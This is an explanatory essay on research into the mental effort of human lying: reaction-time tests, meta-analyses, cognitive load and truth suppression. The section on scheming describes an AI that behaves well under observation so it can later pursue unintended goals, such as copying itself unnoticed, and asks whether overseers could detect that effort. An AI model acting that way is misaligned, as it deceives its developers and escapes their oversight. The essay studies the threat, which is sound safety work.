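# The cognitive cost of human lying and what it suggests about scheming AI

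## Why lying is thought to take effort, and what this has to do with AI

The cognitive cost of lying is the extra mental work of telling a lie instead of the truth. Psychologists have estimated it from response times, errors, brain scans, interviews and people's own reports, often in the hope of building better lie detectors. Researchers who worry that an advanced AI system might hide its aims from its developers also want to know whether hiding them would take the system extra work.

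To lie is to say something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. A boy who broke a vase and tells his mother that the cat did it is lying. Deception is broader and includes any attempt to create a false belief in another person, even by leaving something out or saying true things that mislead. If the boy says only that the cat was in the room that morning, which is true, he deceives his mother without lying.

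Lying is thought to take effort because it may increase cognitive load, the demand that a task makes on limited mental resources such as attention and working memory. Adding 17 and 48 in one's head imposes more load than reading the two numbers aloud. Working memory holds and manipulates a small amount of information for a few seconds, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. A liar may need it to keep the truth in mind while composing something else. A liar may also need response inhibition, the ability to hold back the response that comes first, to avoid blurting out the truth. A French driver in London uses the same ability to resist the habit of keeping right. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* adds task switching, the ability to move attention easily between tasks, because a liar goes back and forth between true and false answers.

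Reaction time is the time between a question and the response, such as the 900 milliseconds between "Are you married?" appearing on a screen and a key press. The lie effect is a person's mean reaction time for lies minus their mean reaction time for truths, and it can also be calculated using error rates. If lying takes extra mental steps, those steps should take extra time.

Researchers compare results across experiments using the effect size d, the difference between two means divided by a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). A d of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, interviewees rated how hard they had found the interview from 1 to 7. Liars gave it 4.47 on average and truth-tellers 2.32. The standard deviations were 1.49 and 1.13, which pool to about 1.32, so d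 = (4.47 − 2.32) / 1.32 = 1.63, a very large effect. Asking unexpected questions instead of expected ones raised the ratings much less, with a d of 0.58. These ratings measure how hard the interview felt, and a person can find something hard without doing it more slowly.

### Where the idea came from

Most accounts start with a 1981 review by the psychologists Miron Zuckerman, Bella DePaulo and Robert Rosenthal. They defined deception as an act meant to foster in someone else a belief that the deceiver considers false (quoted in *Revisiting Deception in Breonna Taylor’s Case*). Their theory had four factors: general arousal, emotions such as guilt and anxiety, a cognitive component, and the liar's attempts to control speech and behaviour to appear honest. They suspected that lying imposes more cognitive load than telling the truth, and that the load might show in slower answers and wider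 pupils. But the theory does not describe the mental operations that would make lying harder, which makes it difficult to predict which lies will be hard, as Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013) point out in *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*.

Later theorists tried to fill the gap. David Buller and Judee Burgoon stressed that a liar faces a listener who reacts, and so has to do several things at once. When there are too many, the liar fails to monitor some of their own behaviour. Siegfried Sporer and Barbara Schwandt based their account on working memory. They argued that a truth-teller retrieves and reconstructs a memory, while a liar has to make up a story or adapt one from past experience, which leaves less capacity for speaking fluently.

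The version that interview researchers use most comes from Aldert Vrij, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, in *Outsmarting the Liars*, list what a liar may have to do that an honest speaker does not, or does less:

- invent a story and check it against everything the listener knows or might find out;
- remember what they have told to whom, so that later versions agree, and avoid offering new leads;
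- watch their own demeanour, because they do not take it for granted that people will believe them;
- watch the listener for signs of suspicion;
- keep reminding themselves to play the role;
- suppress the truth while they are making up the alternative.

They add that the truth often comes to mind automatically, whereas a liar has to call up the lie on purpose.

The list is sensible, but it explains why lying *could* be harder without measuring whether it is. Several items also apply to honest people, who, as Vrij and colleagues note, may fear being disbelieved and may have to think hard about an answer. The psychologist David Neequaye is more critical of such lists. His *A Metascientific Empirical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2022) reviewed 24 publications and found that they reused the same justifications unsystematically, leaving it unclear which one a critical experiment should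 test. His *A Metatheoretical Review of Cognitive Load Lie Detection* (2023) examined seven of the justifications, including suppression of the truth, and judged their theoretical soundness variable and unknown. Neequaye is criticising the use of cognitive load to detect lies, but his criticism also applies to the premise that lying takes more effort. If an experiment finds that lies take longer, the list alone does not show which item was responsible.

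### One lie in four stages

Jeffrey Walczyk, a psychologist at Louisiana Tech University, has done the most to work out the order of these mental operations. *A social-cognitive framework for understanding serious lies* (Walczyk, Harris and colleagues, 2014) proposed Activation-Decision-Construction-Action Theory (ADCAT), which aims to explain how people lie when someone asks them for the truth and the stakes are high. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* (Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto, 2018) summarises a later version of the theory.

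Anna skipped Ben's birthday dinner on Saturday to stay home and watch a film. On Monday Ben asks her where she was.

Ben's question brings the evening on the sofa into Anna's working memory. This step, called activation, normally takes no effort. She also forms a view of why he is asking, since he may be hurt or only making conversation. Activation takes effort mainly when the truth is hard to recall, and then it takes effort for an honest speaker too. If Ben asked about a dinner four years ago, Anna would have to search her memory whether or not she meant to lie.

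Anna then decides whether to lie by weighing the likely result of telling the truth, a hurt friend, against what the available deceptions might achieve. If the question surprises her, she does this quickly and intuitively. Walczyk and colleagues expect her to prefer the smallest deception that will work. Deciding on the spot adds load, but Anna can avoid most of it by deciding on Sunday, after which she only has to remember to lie. The weighing may also be simpler than the theory assumes. Masip's *Testing Walczyk et al.’s ADCAT* reports a 2016 experiment, run with three colleagues, in which people's choice to lie or not was correlated with the consequences they expected from telling the truth, but not with those they expected from lying. If that holds for Anna, she thinks about Ben's feelings and hardly at all about the chance that he will find out.

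The load of construction, the third stage, depends on the kind of deception. Saying "I stayed in" leaves out the reason and takes almost no work. Inventing a surprise visit from a cousin takes a good deal, because the story has to be coherent, detailed enough and consistent with whatever Ben may hear from other people. Walczyk and colleagues expect liars to start from the truth or another real memory and alter it. Anna had a migraine the week before, so she says it happened on Saturday. If she had never had one, she could draw on general knowledge of migraines, and failing that she would have to piece together an excuse from whatever came to mind. Each of these fallbacks adds load and tends to make the lie less plausible. Preparation helps most at this stage, because if Anna works out the lie on Sunday, she only has to recall it on Monday.

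Action is telling the lie. Anna says "I had a migraine" while suppressing the truth about the film and trying to look sorry she missed the party. The truth interferes most when she has already told it to several people and it comes out by habit. Fear of being caught and an unfamiliar setting add to the mental load, while rehearsal reduces it. An unprepared liar may play for time by asking the other person to repeat the question. If Ben gets migraines too and asks which tablets she takes, Anna has to return to construction with no time to prepare.

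In practice, a lie like Anna's would hardly strain anyone. Walczyk and colleagues noted in 2013 that everyday lies carry little load, because people telling them seldom worry about being caught or monitor themselves or the listener. They also listed cases where honesty is harder: the memory is old, the truth needs careful qualification, the speaker has to form a new opinion, or the liar has rehearsed and the truth-teller has not. In one of Walczyk's experiments, college students took longer to recall their real scores on standardised tests than to lie about them. So even the leading theory of why lying takes effort allows for a lie effect below zero. *When deception becomes easy* describes a rival theory, Information Manipulation Theory II, in which lying does not always need more mental resources than honesty.

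The stages also matter when interpreting experiments. When an experimenter tells participants which questions to lie on and they answer by pressing a key, they don't have to decide whether to lie or convince anyone. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs* notes that any slowing in its own test must therefore come from activating the truth or constructing the lie. Such a test can miss a large part of what liars do in everyday life. It can also miss ways that liars save effort, because participants can't choose an easy lie.

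### Scheming and the cost of deceiving

An AI is scheming when it behaves well in training or under observation so that it can later pursue a goal its developers did not intend. For example, a coding model might write sound software while engineers are checking its work so that they will deploy it somewhere it can copy itself unnoticed. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines scheming more narrowly, as performing well in training specifically to gain power for itself or other AIs. He estimated about a 25% chance of this if developers use standard methods to train a goal-directed model, somewhat above human level and aware of its own situation, on long, varied real-world tasks.

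The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, which produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, which is a single run through all the model's layers of computation. Many models also write text for themselves before answering, called reasoning tokens or a chain of thought. For example, a model asked for the price of seven tickets may write out the multiplication before giving the total. A person can pause over a hard question, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a language model's nearest equivalent is to write more reasoning tokens.

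Whether deceiving takes effort matters for scheming AI because training adjusts a model towards whatever behaviour earns better scores. If deceiving uses up effort that could have gone into the task, a deceptive model will score a little worse than an honest one of equal ability, and training that rewards performance might then disfavour the deceiver. Carlsmith counts the extra reasoning that a schemer must do among the reasons for comfort. His argument does not depend on psychology, but human lying is a natural place to look for evidence on whether deceiving takes effort, because researchers have studied it longest. Even clear evidence that lying burdens people would not settle the matter for AI, because deceiving would also have to burden a model, and by enough to affect which behaviour training strengthens.

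### Three questions in one

The claim that "lying is costly" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim that lying takes effort can mean that telling one lie takes more effort than telling one truth. If so, Anna's lie on Monday took more effort than an honest answer would have. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by timing many short answers.

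It can also mean that a lasting deceptive policy takes more effort than an honest one. A deceptive policy is a standing disposition to deceive whenever it serves a goal, and the effort it takes is not simply the effort of one lie multiplied by the number of lies. Some items on Vrij's list, such as remembering who has heard which story, get harder as the deception goes on. Others get easier, because a liar who tells the same story for the tenth time no longer has to make anything up. A policy may also involve very few lies. An embezzling accountant does honest bookkeeping most of the day, and her extra effort, if any, goes into watching for the moments when honesty would expose her. A schemer would resemble her, since it would behave well nearly all the time. The argument about training therefore depends more on the effort of maintaining the policy than on the effort of a single lie, although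 single lies are much easier to study.

The claim that lying takes effort can also mean that an observer can see the effort. *Lying Takes Time*, by Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, pooled computerised reaction-time tests and found that people responded much more slowly when lying (d = 1.049). For interviews, it cites an earlier meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues that found almost no difference in response time (d = 0.02). In 1981, Zuckerman, DePaulo and Rosenthal had found only a small one (d = 0.13). Suchotzki and colleagues attribute part of the gap to measurement, since interview researchers often used stopwatches, took few measurements per person and did not ask anyone to answer quickly. But a real interviewer has the same limitations. Vrij and Leal (2023) still hold that lying in interviews is typically more taxing than telling the truth, though they no longer recommend exposing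 liars by adding to their mental load, because the differences this produces are too weak to be useful.

Brennan and Hutchison (2026), in *The Role of Attentional Control in Deception While Under Cognitive Load*, found that people's attentional control, their ability to keep their mind on a task, was related to how fast they lied but not to whether others detected the lie. Reaction times were related to detection accuracy, so the effort was not completely hidden. For an AI, the training argument doesn't require anyone to observe the effort, only that it lower the AI's score. An overseer who hopes to catch a schemer by its effort does need to see it, but she can look where no interviewer can, such as in the model's reasoning tokens and the activity inside its layers.

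## Timed laboratory tests of lying

One way to measure the effort of a single lie is to ask someone many short questions on a computer, have them lie on some and tell the truth on others, and compare how long the answers take. Psychologists tried an earlier version with word associations early in the twentieth century, but got inconsistent results and largely lost interest from about 1940 to 1990. They returned to the method when computers let them time key presses to the millisecond. Most of the evidence now comes from four tests, which differ in how they get people to lie.

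### The four tests

Spence and colleagues at Sheffield University published the Sheffield Lie Test in 2001. A participant first fills in a questionnaire about what she has done that day. Suppose she reports that she drank water. Later the question "Did you drink water?" (an example from *Learning to Lie*) appears on the screen with the labels YES and NO. If the labels are yellow, she has to answer truthfully by pressing YES, and if they are blue, she has to lie by pressing NO. Half the participants get the colours the other way round, in case people react faster to one of them. Each question comes up in both colours, so the experimenter can compare a lie and a truth about the same fact. *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?* describes a version in which people respond to 36 statements twice each, and the colour changes after every six.

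In the Differentiation of Deception task, which dates from 1988, people lie in response to one set of questions and tell the truth in response to another. In an example from PsyPost's *Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing*, a participant told to lie about her origin might see "Birth country = Germany?" and have to answer yes, although she was born elsewhere. She answers truthfully on every other topic. The drawback is that her lies and truths concern different facts, so one set of answers may be slower only because those facts are harder to recall.

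The Concealed Information Test measures whether someone recognises a detail that he is hiding. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (Verschuere, Köbis and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with a man called Twan who is using a false identity. Names appear one at a time, and he has to press YES for one name chosen in advance, Ramses, and NO for all the others. Having to spot Ramses stops him from pressing NO without reading. NO is a true answer for irrelevant names such as Luka, but a lie for Twan. His lie effect is his mean response time for his own name minus his mean response time for the irrelevant names.

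The autobiographical Implicit Association Test involves at most an indirect form of deception, because the person taking it never gives anyone a false answer. Suppose a man robbed a bank and claims that he was at the cinema. He sorts statements using two keys. Some statements are obviously true ("I'm currently doing a computerized test"), some are obviously false, and the rest are about the robbery or the cinema. In one block of trials, the left key is for true statements and statements about the robbery, and the right key is for false statements and statements about the cinema. In the other block, the robbery and cinema statements swap keys. The robber should be slower in that block, because he has to press the key for false statements when he reads about a robbery he remembers committing.

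### How to calculate a lie effect

Suppose someone's four lies took 1,050, 1,120, 980 and 1,090 milliseconds, and her four truthful answers took 900, 960, 880 and 940. The means are 1,060 and 920, so her lie effect is 140 milliseconds. If she pressed the wrong key on 15% of the lie trials and 5% of the truth trials, her lie effect in errors is 10 percentage points. Researchers usually leave wrong answers out of the timing and limit the influence of extreme times. They also need many more than four answers of each kind, because reaction times vary a lot from one question to the next.

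The effect size d needs more care here, because each person is compared with herself. Verschuere and in ´t Hout (2016), in *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature*, gave a Sheffield Lie Test to 50 violent offenders in Dutch institutions. They took 1,525 milliseconds on average to lie and 1,422 to tell the truth, a gap of 103. The standard deviations were 284 and 250, but men who were slow at lying were also slow at telling the truth (the correlation was 0.89), so the gap itself varied much less from man to man:

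standard deviation of the gap = √(284² + 250² − 2 × 0.89 × 284 × 250) ≈ 130

d = 103 / 130 ≈ 0.79

Dividing the same 103 milliseconds by the ordinary spread between people, about 268 milliseconds, would give a d of about 0.4. The meta-analyses of interviews calculated d this way, comparing separate groups. The difference in calculation therefore explains part of why the effect is large in computer tests and almost absent in interviews, but it cannot reduce a clear difference to none.

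### What 114 studies found

Suchotzki and colleagues pooled 114 studies with 3,307 participants, each of whom had both lied and told the truth at least 20 times. In the 90 studies that reported mean times, lies took an average of 115 milliseconds longer than truthful answers. The uncorrected effect size (d) was 1.256. Small studies with small effects seemed to be missing, probably because journals prefer striking results. Filling in an estimated 23 missing studies lowered d to 1.049, with a 95% interval from 0.930 to 1.169. If the gap follows a bell curve, a d of 1.049 means that about 85 people in 100 are slower when they lie.

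The correction is only an estimate, but a second piece of evidence also suggests that publication bias did not create the effect. In 41 of the studies, reaction time was a by-product of research on something else, such as brain activity, so publication depended less on the reaction-time results. The effect in those studies was 1.064.

The results for each test, before correction, were:

| Test | Studies | Mean gap in milliseconds | d |
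|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield Lie Test | 55 | 180 | 1.29 |
| Differentiation of Deception | 16 | 106 | 1.35 |
| Concealed Information Test | 34 | 49 | 1.30 |
| Autobiographical Implicit Association Test | 9 | 149 | 0.82 |

Not every study reported its mean times, and the 149 milliseconds in the last row is based on only three that did. The d measures how consistently people slow down when they lie, and the gap in milliseconds measures how much. The Concealed Information Test has a much smaller gap than the Sheffield Lie Test but the same d, because its gap varies less from person to person. The gap is probably the better guide to the effort of lying, and it is between a twentieth and a fifth of a second.

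The results also vary widely around the average. About 84% of the variance between them reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. Effects in single studies ranged from just below zero to 3.6. None of these studies found people significantly faster when lying, which impressed Suchotzki and colleagues because some theories predict that result. But they had excluded one study in which people were much faster when lying (d = −6.9). The exclusion was reasonable, because people in that study pressed YES only on rare truthful trials and NO on all others, and people are slow to give a rare response. The design of a test can therefore outweigh any effect of lying.

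Suchotzki and colleagues did not pool error rates, so the evidence on errors comes from individual experiments. The offenders in Verschuere and in ´t Hout's experiment pressed the wrong key on 32% of the lie trials and 18% of the truth trials (d = 1.11). Their task was unusually complicated because they had to press another key before each question to declare whether they were about to lie. Students in a simpler version also made more errors when lying (Schnuerch, Schmuck and Gibbons, 2024, *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution*). Errors matter because people may answer more slowly in order to be more accurate. In these two experiments, people were both slower and less accurate when lying, so extra care alone does not explain why their lies took longer.

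### Trying to beat the test

Real liars want to avoid detection, but most participants in these studies had no reason to care. In 23 of the studies, experimenters told participants to lie as convincingly as possible or to try to beat the test. The lie effect was smaller in those studies (d = 1.00) than in the 85 without such instructions (d = 1.33). Motivated liars may concentrate better or slow down their truthful answers to hide the difference in response time.

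The comparison is weaker than it looks because all nine studies that used the autobiographical Implicit Association Test, which produces smaller effects anyway, were among the 23. Within the Concealed Information Test alone, the effect was 1.39 without the instruction and 1.11 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. So wanting to lie well may reduce the gap somewhat, but there is no sign that it removes it.

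Coaching reduces the lie effect much more. Suchotzki and colleagues separately pooled 17 studies, with 348 participants, in which the experimenters explained how the test worked or how to beat it. Some told people to slow down when answering truthfully, others to press their toes against the floor on truthful trials. The lie effect fell to 0.128, with a 95% interval from −0.172 to 0.429, so it may have been zero. Nine of the 17 studies used the autobiographical Implicit Association Test, which is probably the easiest to fake because a person can slow down for a whole block instead of deciding trial by trial.

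A participant who delays her truthful answers hides the difference in response time between them and her lies, but lying is no easier for her, and she may have given herself more to do. The coaching studies are therefore evidence about whether an observer can see the effort of lying, but provide little evidence about whether the effort is there. Without coaching, an observer can do fairly well. According to an earlier review that Suchotzki and colleagues cite, reaction times in the Concealed Information Test correctly identify which of two people is hiding something about 82% of the time.

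### Giving liars a second task

If lying uses more of a limited mental capacity than honesty does, taking away some of that capacity should impair lying more. For example, holding a string of letters in mind while answering questions should make people slightly worse at answering truthfully and much worse at lying, which would widen the gap in performance between the two.

Verschuere and colleagues tested this prediction by pooling 21 studies, 11 of them unpublished, with 792 participants. In 12 of the studies the load was an extra task like the string of letters. The rest used a foreign language, time pressure, stress, lack of sleep or a tiring task beforehand. Without the load, lies took 186 milliseconds longer than truthful answers (1,205 versus 1,019). With it, the gap shrank to 147 milliseconds (1,201 versus 1,054). Load significantly narrowed the gap in eight of the 21 studies and significantly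 widened it in only two.

This is a problem for the simple theory, because if truth-telling and lying drew on the same limited supply and lying drew more, lies should have slowed down first, and they did not slow down at all. Verschuere and colleagues suggest that people normally tell the truth quickly because it comes to mind with little effort, and that load interferes with this retrieval. They compare the truth to a fast car and the lie to a slow one, which move at the same speed in a traffic jam. If they are right, the lie effect depends on both how easy it is to tell the truth and how hard it is to lie, and should shrink whenever the truth is hard to retrieve.

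Another possibility is that lying adds a step that takes time but uses little of the capacity that the second task needs. *The path of dishonesty* recorded the brain activity of 150 people and traced the delay to one additional process just before a dishonest response. Such a step would leave the gap about the same under load. It would not explain why the gap narrowed, but the narrowing is the less certain part of the result. The average change was −0.18 (measured much like d), with a 95% interval from −0.35 to −0.02. The change was largest in the three foreign-language studies, at −0.56. In the 12 studies with an extra task, it was −0.13, which is compatible with no change.

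The loads may also have been too weak or too varied. Verschuere and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether a tiring task beforehand strains people at all. In *Reaction Time as an Actual and a Perceived Cue to Deception*, Brennan and Hutchison (2025) again found that lies took longer, but load had different effects in their two experiments, and they came to doubt that their way of imposing it was valid.

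Verschuere and colleagues still take the slower lies as support for the view that lying needs more effort. That is reasonable if "effort" means extra processing time, but harder to defend if it means using up a shared capacity that other tasks also need. In that case, lying and a second task should interfere with each other, and in these studies they mostly did not.

### Lying in a foreign language

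Foreign-language studies give the clearest example of a narrower gap between lying and truth-telling times. In three experiments published in 2018, Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer asked native German speakers questions in German and in English. The lie effect, the extra time people take to lie, was smaller in English, mostly because people told the truth more slowly. The simple theory predicts a larger effect in English, because speaking a foreign language takes more effort.

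Researchers in Amsterdam then repeated one of the experiments with 63 native Dutch speakers. The participants heard questions such as "Is your mother from Japan?" and answered aloud, lying or telling the truth depending on the colour of a dot. Their lies took 308 milliseconds longer than their truthful answers in Dutch, but only 156 milliseconds longer in English. Again the truthful answers were slower in English, while the lies took about the same time in both languages.

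This fits the idea that mental load removes the speed advantage of telling the truth. Another possible explanation is that people often feel less emotion in a foreign language, so lying in English may feel less uncomfortable, which may offset the added difficulty of using the language. Neither explanation is established. If slow retrieval in English fully explained the result, people with weaker English might be expected to show the largest change, but in the Dutch experiment the size of the change was unrelated to participants' English proficiency.

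### Lies that people choose to tell

In nearly all of these tests, the experimenter decides when participants lie. *Telling Lies* (Williams, Bott and colleagues, 2013) compared ordered lies with chosen ones. Participants saw a coloured square and either named its colour or claimed it was a different one. The difference in response time between lies and truths was larger when the experimenter told participants whether to lie than when they chose for themselves. This may be because people who choose have to make a decision before telling the truth as well as before lying.

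Three small experiments that Suchotzki and colleagues pooled also suggest that the usual figures may overstate the delay for lies people choose to tell. These experiments let participants decide when to lie, and their effect sizes were 0.42, 0.43 and 0.58, less than half the uncorrected average. The evidence is weak because each experiment had only 12 to 16 participants.

Verschuere and in ´t Hout also included questions on which the offenders could choose whether to lie. They lied on only 22% of these, and 42% of the men never lied when given the choice. People who can pick between two tasks tend to pick the easier one, so this could be a sign that lying is harder than telling the truth. However, the men lost money for slow or wrong answers, so they may have told the truth to avoid the fines.

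Suchotzki and colleagues discuss experiments in which participants could earn more money by lying, and lied more often when they were tired or in a hurry. In such cases, lying may be the tempting first response, and honesty may require deliberation. This finding and those from the timed tests can both be true, because these experiments measure how often people lie, while the timed tests measure how long a lie takes. Someone could decide to lie on impulse and still need an extra tenth of a second to tell the lie.

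It also matters whether people chose to do what they are hiding. In a typical experiment, participants commit a pretend crime because the experimenter told them to. *Memory-based Deception Detection* describes self-initiated cheating as a key part of real deception that the pooled studies lack, and aims to extend the reaction-time evidence to people who cheated without being told to.

### Short answers that deceive nobody

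The test measures how long a person takes to give a deliberately wrong answer. A woman who presses NO to "Did you drink water?" because the labels are blue is not really lying, since the experimenter ordered the false answer and knows it is false. People are generally slower when they have to reverse their first response, for instance when they must press the left key for an arrow that points right. Some of the lie effect could come from this reversal, whether or not deception is involved. Suchotzki and colleagues could not separate the effect of reversal from that of deception, because the required response conflicted with the truthful one in almost every study they pooled.

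Participants also have to switch between lying and telling the truth, sometimes from one second to the next. Switching slows people down in most tasks, though Suchotzki and colleagues cite evidence that it does not explain the whole lie effect. People also get relatively faster at lying when a larger share of their answers in the test are lies.

Warning people that they will have to lie does not remove the delay. Schnuerch and colleagues asked 44 students to sort words into furniture and clothing, and a coloured cross showed them whether to answer falsely one and a half to two seconds before each word appeared. The students were still slower when they answered falsely, and the gap was no smaller in the second half of the 400-trial session. They knew that they would have to lie, but they could not work out the lie until they saw the word, whereas a criminal with a prepared alibi has worked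 it out in advance. Lying may also have stayed slow because only a fifth of the trials called for it.

The standard tests also require hardly any invention, because a yes-or-no question has only one false answer. When Williams and colleagues let people choose from two or three possible lies instead of one, lying slowed them down more. A made-up account of a weekend has far more than three possible versions, so the standard tests probably understate the effort that elaborate lies take.

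Timed tests may overstate how much harder some simple lies are than telling the truth. In *Can You Catch a Liar?*, people took only 26 milliseconds longer to lie (548) than to tell the truth (522). The delay came from denying true statements. Agreeing with a false statement took no longer than honestly rejecting it. If this holds more widely, denying a fact slows people down, but agreeing to a falsehood may not.

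### Faster lies at a virtual airport

The clearest result in the opposite direction comes from a more lifelike experiment, *Jumping the gun* (Mapala, Warmelink and Linkenauger, 2017). Forty students packed a bag and then put on a headset that showed an airport security checkpoint. Half had packed forbidden items, such as a hammer, scissors and lighter fluid, and had to lie about them. An armed virtual guard asked 16 yes-or-no questions, eight about forbidden items (such as "Are you carrying any sharp objects?") and eight about other things (such as "Did you pack your bag yourself?").

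The smugglers took 0.84 seconds on average to answer when they lied and 0.95 seconds when they told the truth (d = 0.61). The honest travellers took 0.93 seconds for both kinds of question, so the questions about forbidden items were not simply easier. Mapala and colleagues think it unlikely that nervousness sped the smugglers up, since it should have made all their answers faster. They suggest that the smugglers answered quickly, perhaps without meaning to, to seem confident. They also note that everyone at a checkpoint knows the "right" answer, so a smuggler doesn't have to invent one.

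A smuggler can also follow a simple rule of denying that she has anything forbidden. She can have that answer ready before the guard finishes speaking, whereas "Are you carrying any food items?" makes her think about what is in the bag. People taking the Sheffield Lie Test cannot prepare their answers this way, because the correct answer depends on the colour of the labels, which keeps changing.

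The experiment was small, and it mainly compared the same people's answers to different questions. On the forbidden-item questions alone, the smugglers were not significantly faster than the honest travellers (p = 0.099; researchers usually require less than 0.05). Although the guard was more intimidating than a row of coloured labels, nobody risked arrest. Even so, like many real liars, the smugglers had a single lie to maintain and knew which questions were coming, and they showed no sign of the delay that reliably appears when a computer tells people to lie.

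## Evidence that liars first call up the truth and then hold it back

The smugglers at the virtual airport could have their denials ready before the guard finished speaking, so they may not have thought about the truth at all. Most explanations of the lie effect, including Walczyk's, assume that liars call up the truth first and then hold it back. Researchers have looked for the same sequence inside language models, so the strength of the evidence in people matters for that work too.

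According to these explanations, the truth becomes active before the lie does, and the liar then uses response inhibition to hold it back. The first claim could be right and the second wrong. Suppose Ben asks Anna whether she was at home on Saturday, and she falsely says no. She may recall that she was at home, work out the opposite and say it, much as she would work out the opposite of "north". This takes one more step than answering honestly, so it is slower, but it doesn't require her to hold anything back.

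### Signs that the truth comes first

In *Lying relies on the truth*, Debey, De Houwer and Verschuere tested whether people use the truth to produce a lie. They gave 26 students a Sheffield Lie Test with questions such as "Are you a student?" The word YES or NO appeared above and below the last word of the question, and the students had to ignore it. When they had to lie, they made errors on 11.2% of answers if the screen showed the true answer, against 15.6% if it showed the false answer, even though the false answer was the one they had to give. They were also 22 milliseconds faster when the screen showed the true answer. This is probably because a student who lies about being a student has to arrive at "yes" before she can turn it into "no", and seeing YES helps her arrive there.

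In a second experiment, with 49 students, the extra words gave the true answer on three quarters of the trials for one group and on one quarter for the other. In the first group, people lied 71 milliseconds faster with true words on the screen than with false ones. In the second group, the difference was only 11 milliseconds, which could be due to chance. This makes sense if the first group paid more attention to the words because they were usually true.

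In a less favourable comparison, people lied faster still when the screen showed meaningless symbols instead of words (1,263 milliseconds, against 1,289 with true words). Debey and colleagues argue that symbols are a poor baseline because people process them more easily than words. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves open whether seeing the truth helps a liar or only hinders her less than seeing the lie does.

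The pattern also appears when nobody is lying. The idea for the test came from a 1977 experiment in which people saw the name of a season in coloured ink and had to name the season opposite to the one that the colour suggested. When the ink was yellow, for summer, people found it easier to say "winter" if the printed word was SUMMER than if it was WINTER. People seem to find an opposite by first thinking of the original, and a false answer to a yes-or-no question is the opposite of the true one. In an earlier study by Walczyk and colleagues, 76% of participants said that they lied in answer to such questions by reversing the truth. For open-ended questions, 70% said that they used the truth as a cue for inventing the lie, but people are not always right about how they think.

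Other researchers found traces of the true answer in people's movements. In an experiment that Debey and colleagues cite, people answered questions such as "Have you ever eaten pizza?" by moving a Nintendo Wii remote towards YES or NO in the corners of a large screen. A circle turned red when they had to lie. Honest answers took a fairly direct path, but when people lied, the path bent towards the true answer before reaching the false one. A key press would have shown only that the lie took longer, whereas the bend indicates that the truth was competing with it.

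The bend was largest when people falsely answered yes. Those answers took 2.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.4 seconds for an honest no. This conflicts with *Can You Catch a Liar?*, where agreeing with a false statement took no longer than honestly rejecting one.

Two more experiments measured muscle activity. In one, people moved their left or right arm to say whether a word was old or new, and pretended that some of the old words were new. When they lied, the arm for the true answer more often tensed briefly before the other arm responded. In the other, researchers stimulated the part of the brain that controls movement while people prepared to lie about whether they knew a face. The stimulation makes the fingers twitch, and a stronger twitch means a finger is closer to moving. The twitch became stronger in the finger people would have used to tell the truth than in the one they were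 about to use to lie.

These experiments are good evidence that the true answer begins to drive the response, at least when someone has just been told to lie. They also suggest a conflict, since a half-started movement has to stop. But it could stop because the lie becomes stronger, without any separate act of suppressing the truth.

### Lies with almost nothing to invent

Williams and colleagues tried to isolate suppression by removing the other work that a liar does. In the simplest version of their task, people named the colour of a square that was either red or blue, so there was only one possible lie, and the computer told them when to lie. They had nothing to decide and almost nothing to invent, yet they took 64 milliseconds longer to lie than to tell the truth. Williams and colleagues conclude that people needed the extra time to suppress the true colour.

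This argument works by elimination, so it depends on ruling out every other explanation. Williams and colleagues describe a version of their own explanation in which the delay comes from retrieving two answers, first the truth and then the lie. Retrieving both would take extra time even if discarding the truth took no effort.

Part of the delay comes instead from choosing between possible lies. Giving people a second possible lie slowed their lies from 866 to 937 milliseconds but left their truthful answers at about 810. Adding a third made no measurable difference. Having to choose therefore seems to add a single delay that does not grow with each extra option. When a rule banned one colour as a lie, people were about 50 milliseconds faster on trials where this left them only one possible lie than on trials where they still had two. They had apparently ruled out the banned colour before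 choosing.

### Reading a delta plot

The most direct behavioural test of suppression uses a delta plot, which graphs how the lie effect changes between a person's fastest and slowest answers. To draw one, a researcher sorts the person's truthful answers from fastest to slowest and divides them into four equal groups, then does the same with the lies. For each quarter, she subtracts the mean truthful time from the mean lying time and plots the difference against the average response time.

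The line normally rises because differences between reaction times usually grow as answers get slower, just as a route to work that takes 10% longer than another adds more minutes when traffic is slow. But in certain tasks where people have to resist a tempting response, such as the urge to press the button on the right when a light on the right means they should press the left one, the gap often shrinks among the slowest answers. A common explanation is that inhibition takes time to build up, so it helps slow answers more than fast ones. If lying involves inhibition, its delta plot should also flatten or fall.

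Debey, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2015), in *Suppressing the truth as a mechanism of deception*, had students perform simple actions, such as throwing a ball, and then lie or tell the truth about them. They split 34 students into halves with small and large lie effects, on the assumption that people with small lie effects are better at inhibition. The gaps between lies and truths, in milliseconds, were:

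| Quarter of answers | Students with small lie effects | Students with large lie effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 68 | 136 |
| Second | 84 | 218 |
| Third | 45 | 294 |
| Slowest | −86 | 363 |

In the half of students with large lie effects, the gap between lying and truth-telling times keeps growing as responses get slower. In the other half, the gap falls by 131 milliseconds between the third and the slowest quarter, while the average response time grows by about 944 milliseconds, giving a slope of about −0.14. In their slowest answers, these students lied faster than they told the truth. In an earlier experiment with 54 students, the gap for the half who were better at lying levelled off but did not fall.

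The reversal matters because the truth might simply fade from mind after a second or so, without anyone suppressing it. Fading could close the gap between lies and truths, but it could not make lies faster. Active suppression could, because it would make the true answer harder to give than the false one. However, the reversal is the least certain part of the result (p = 0.07).

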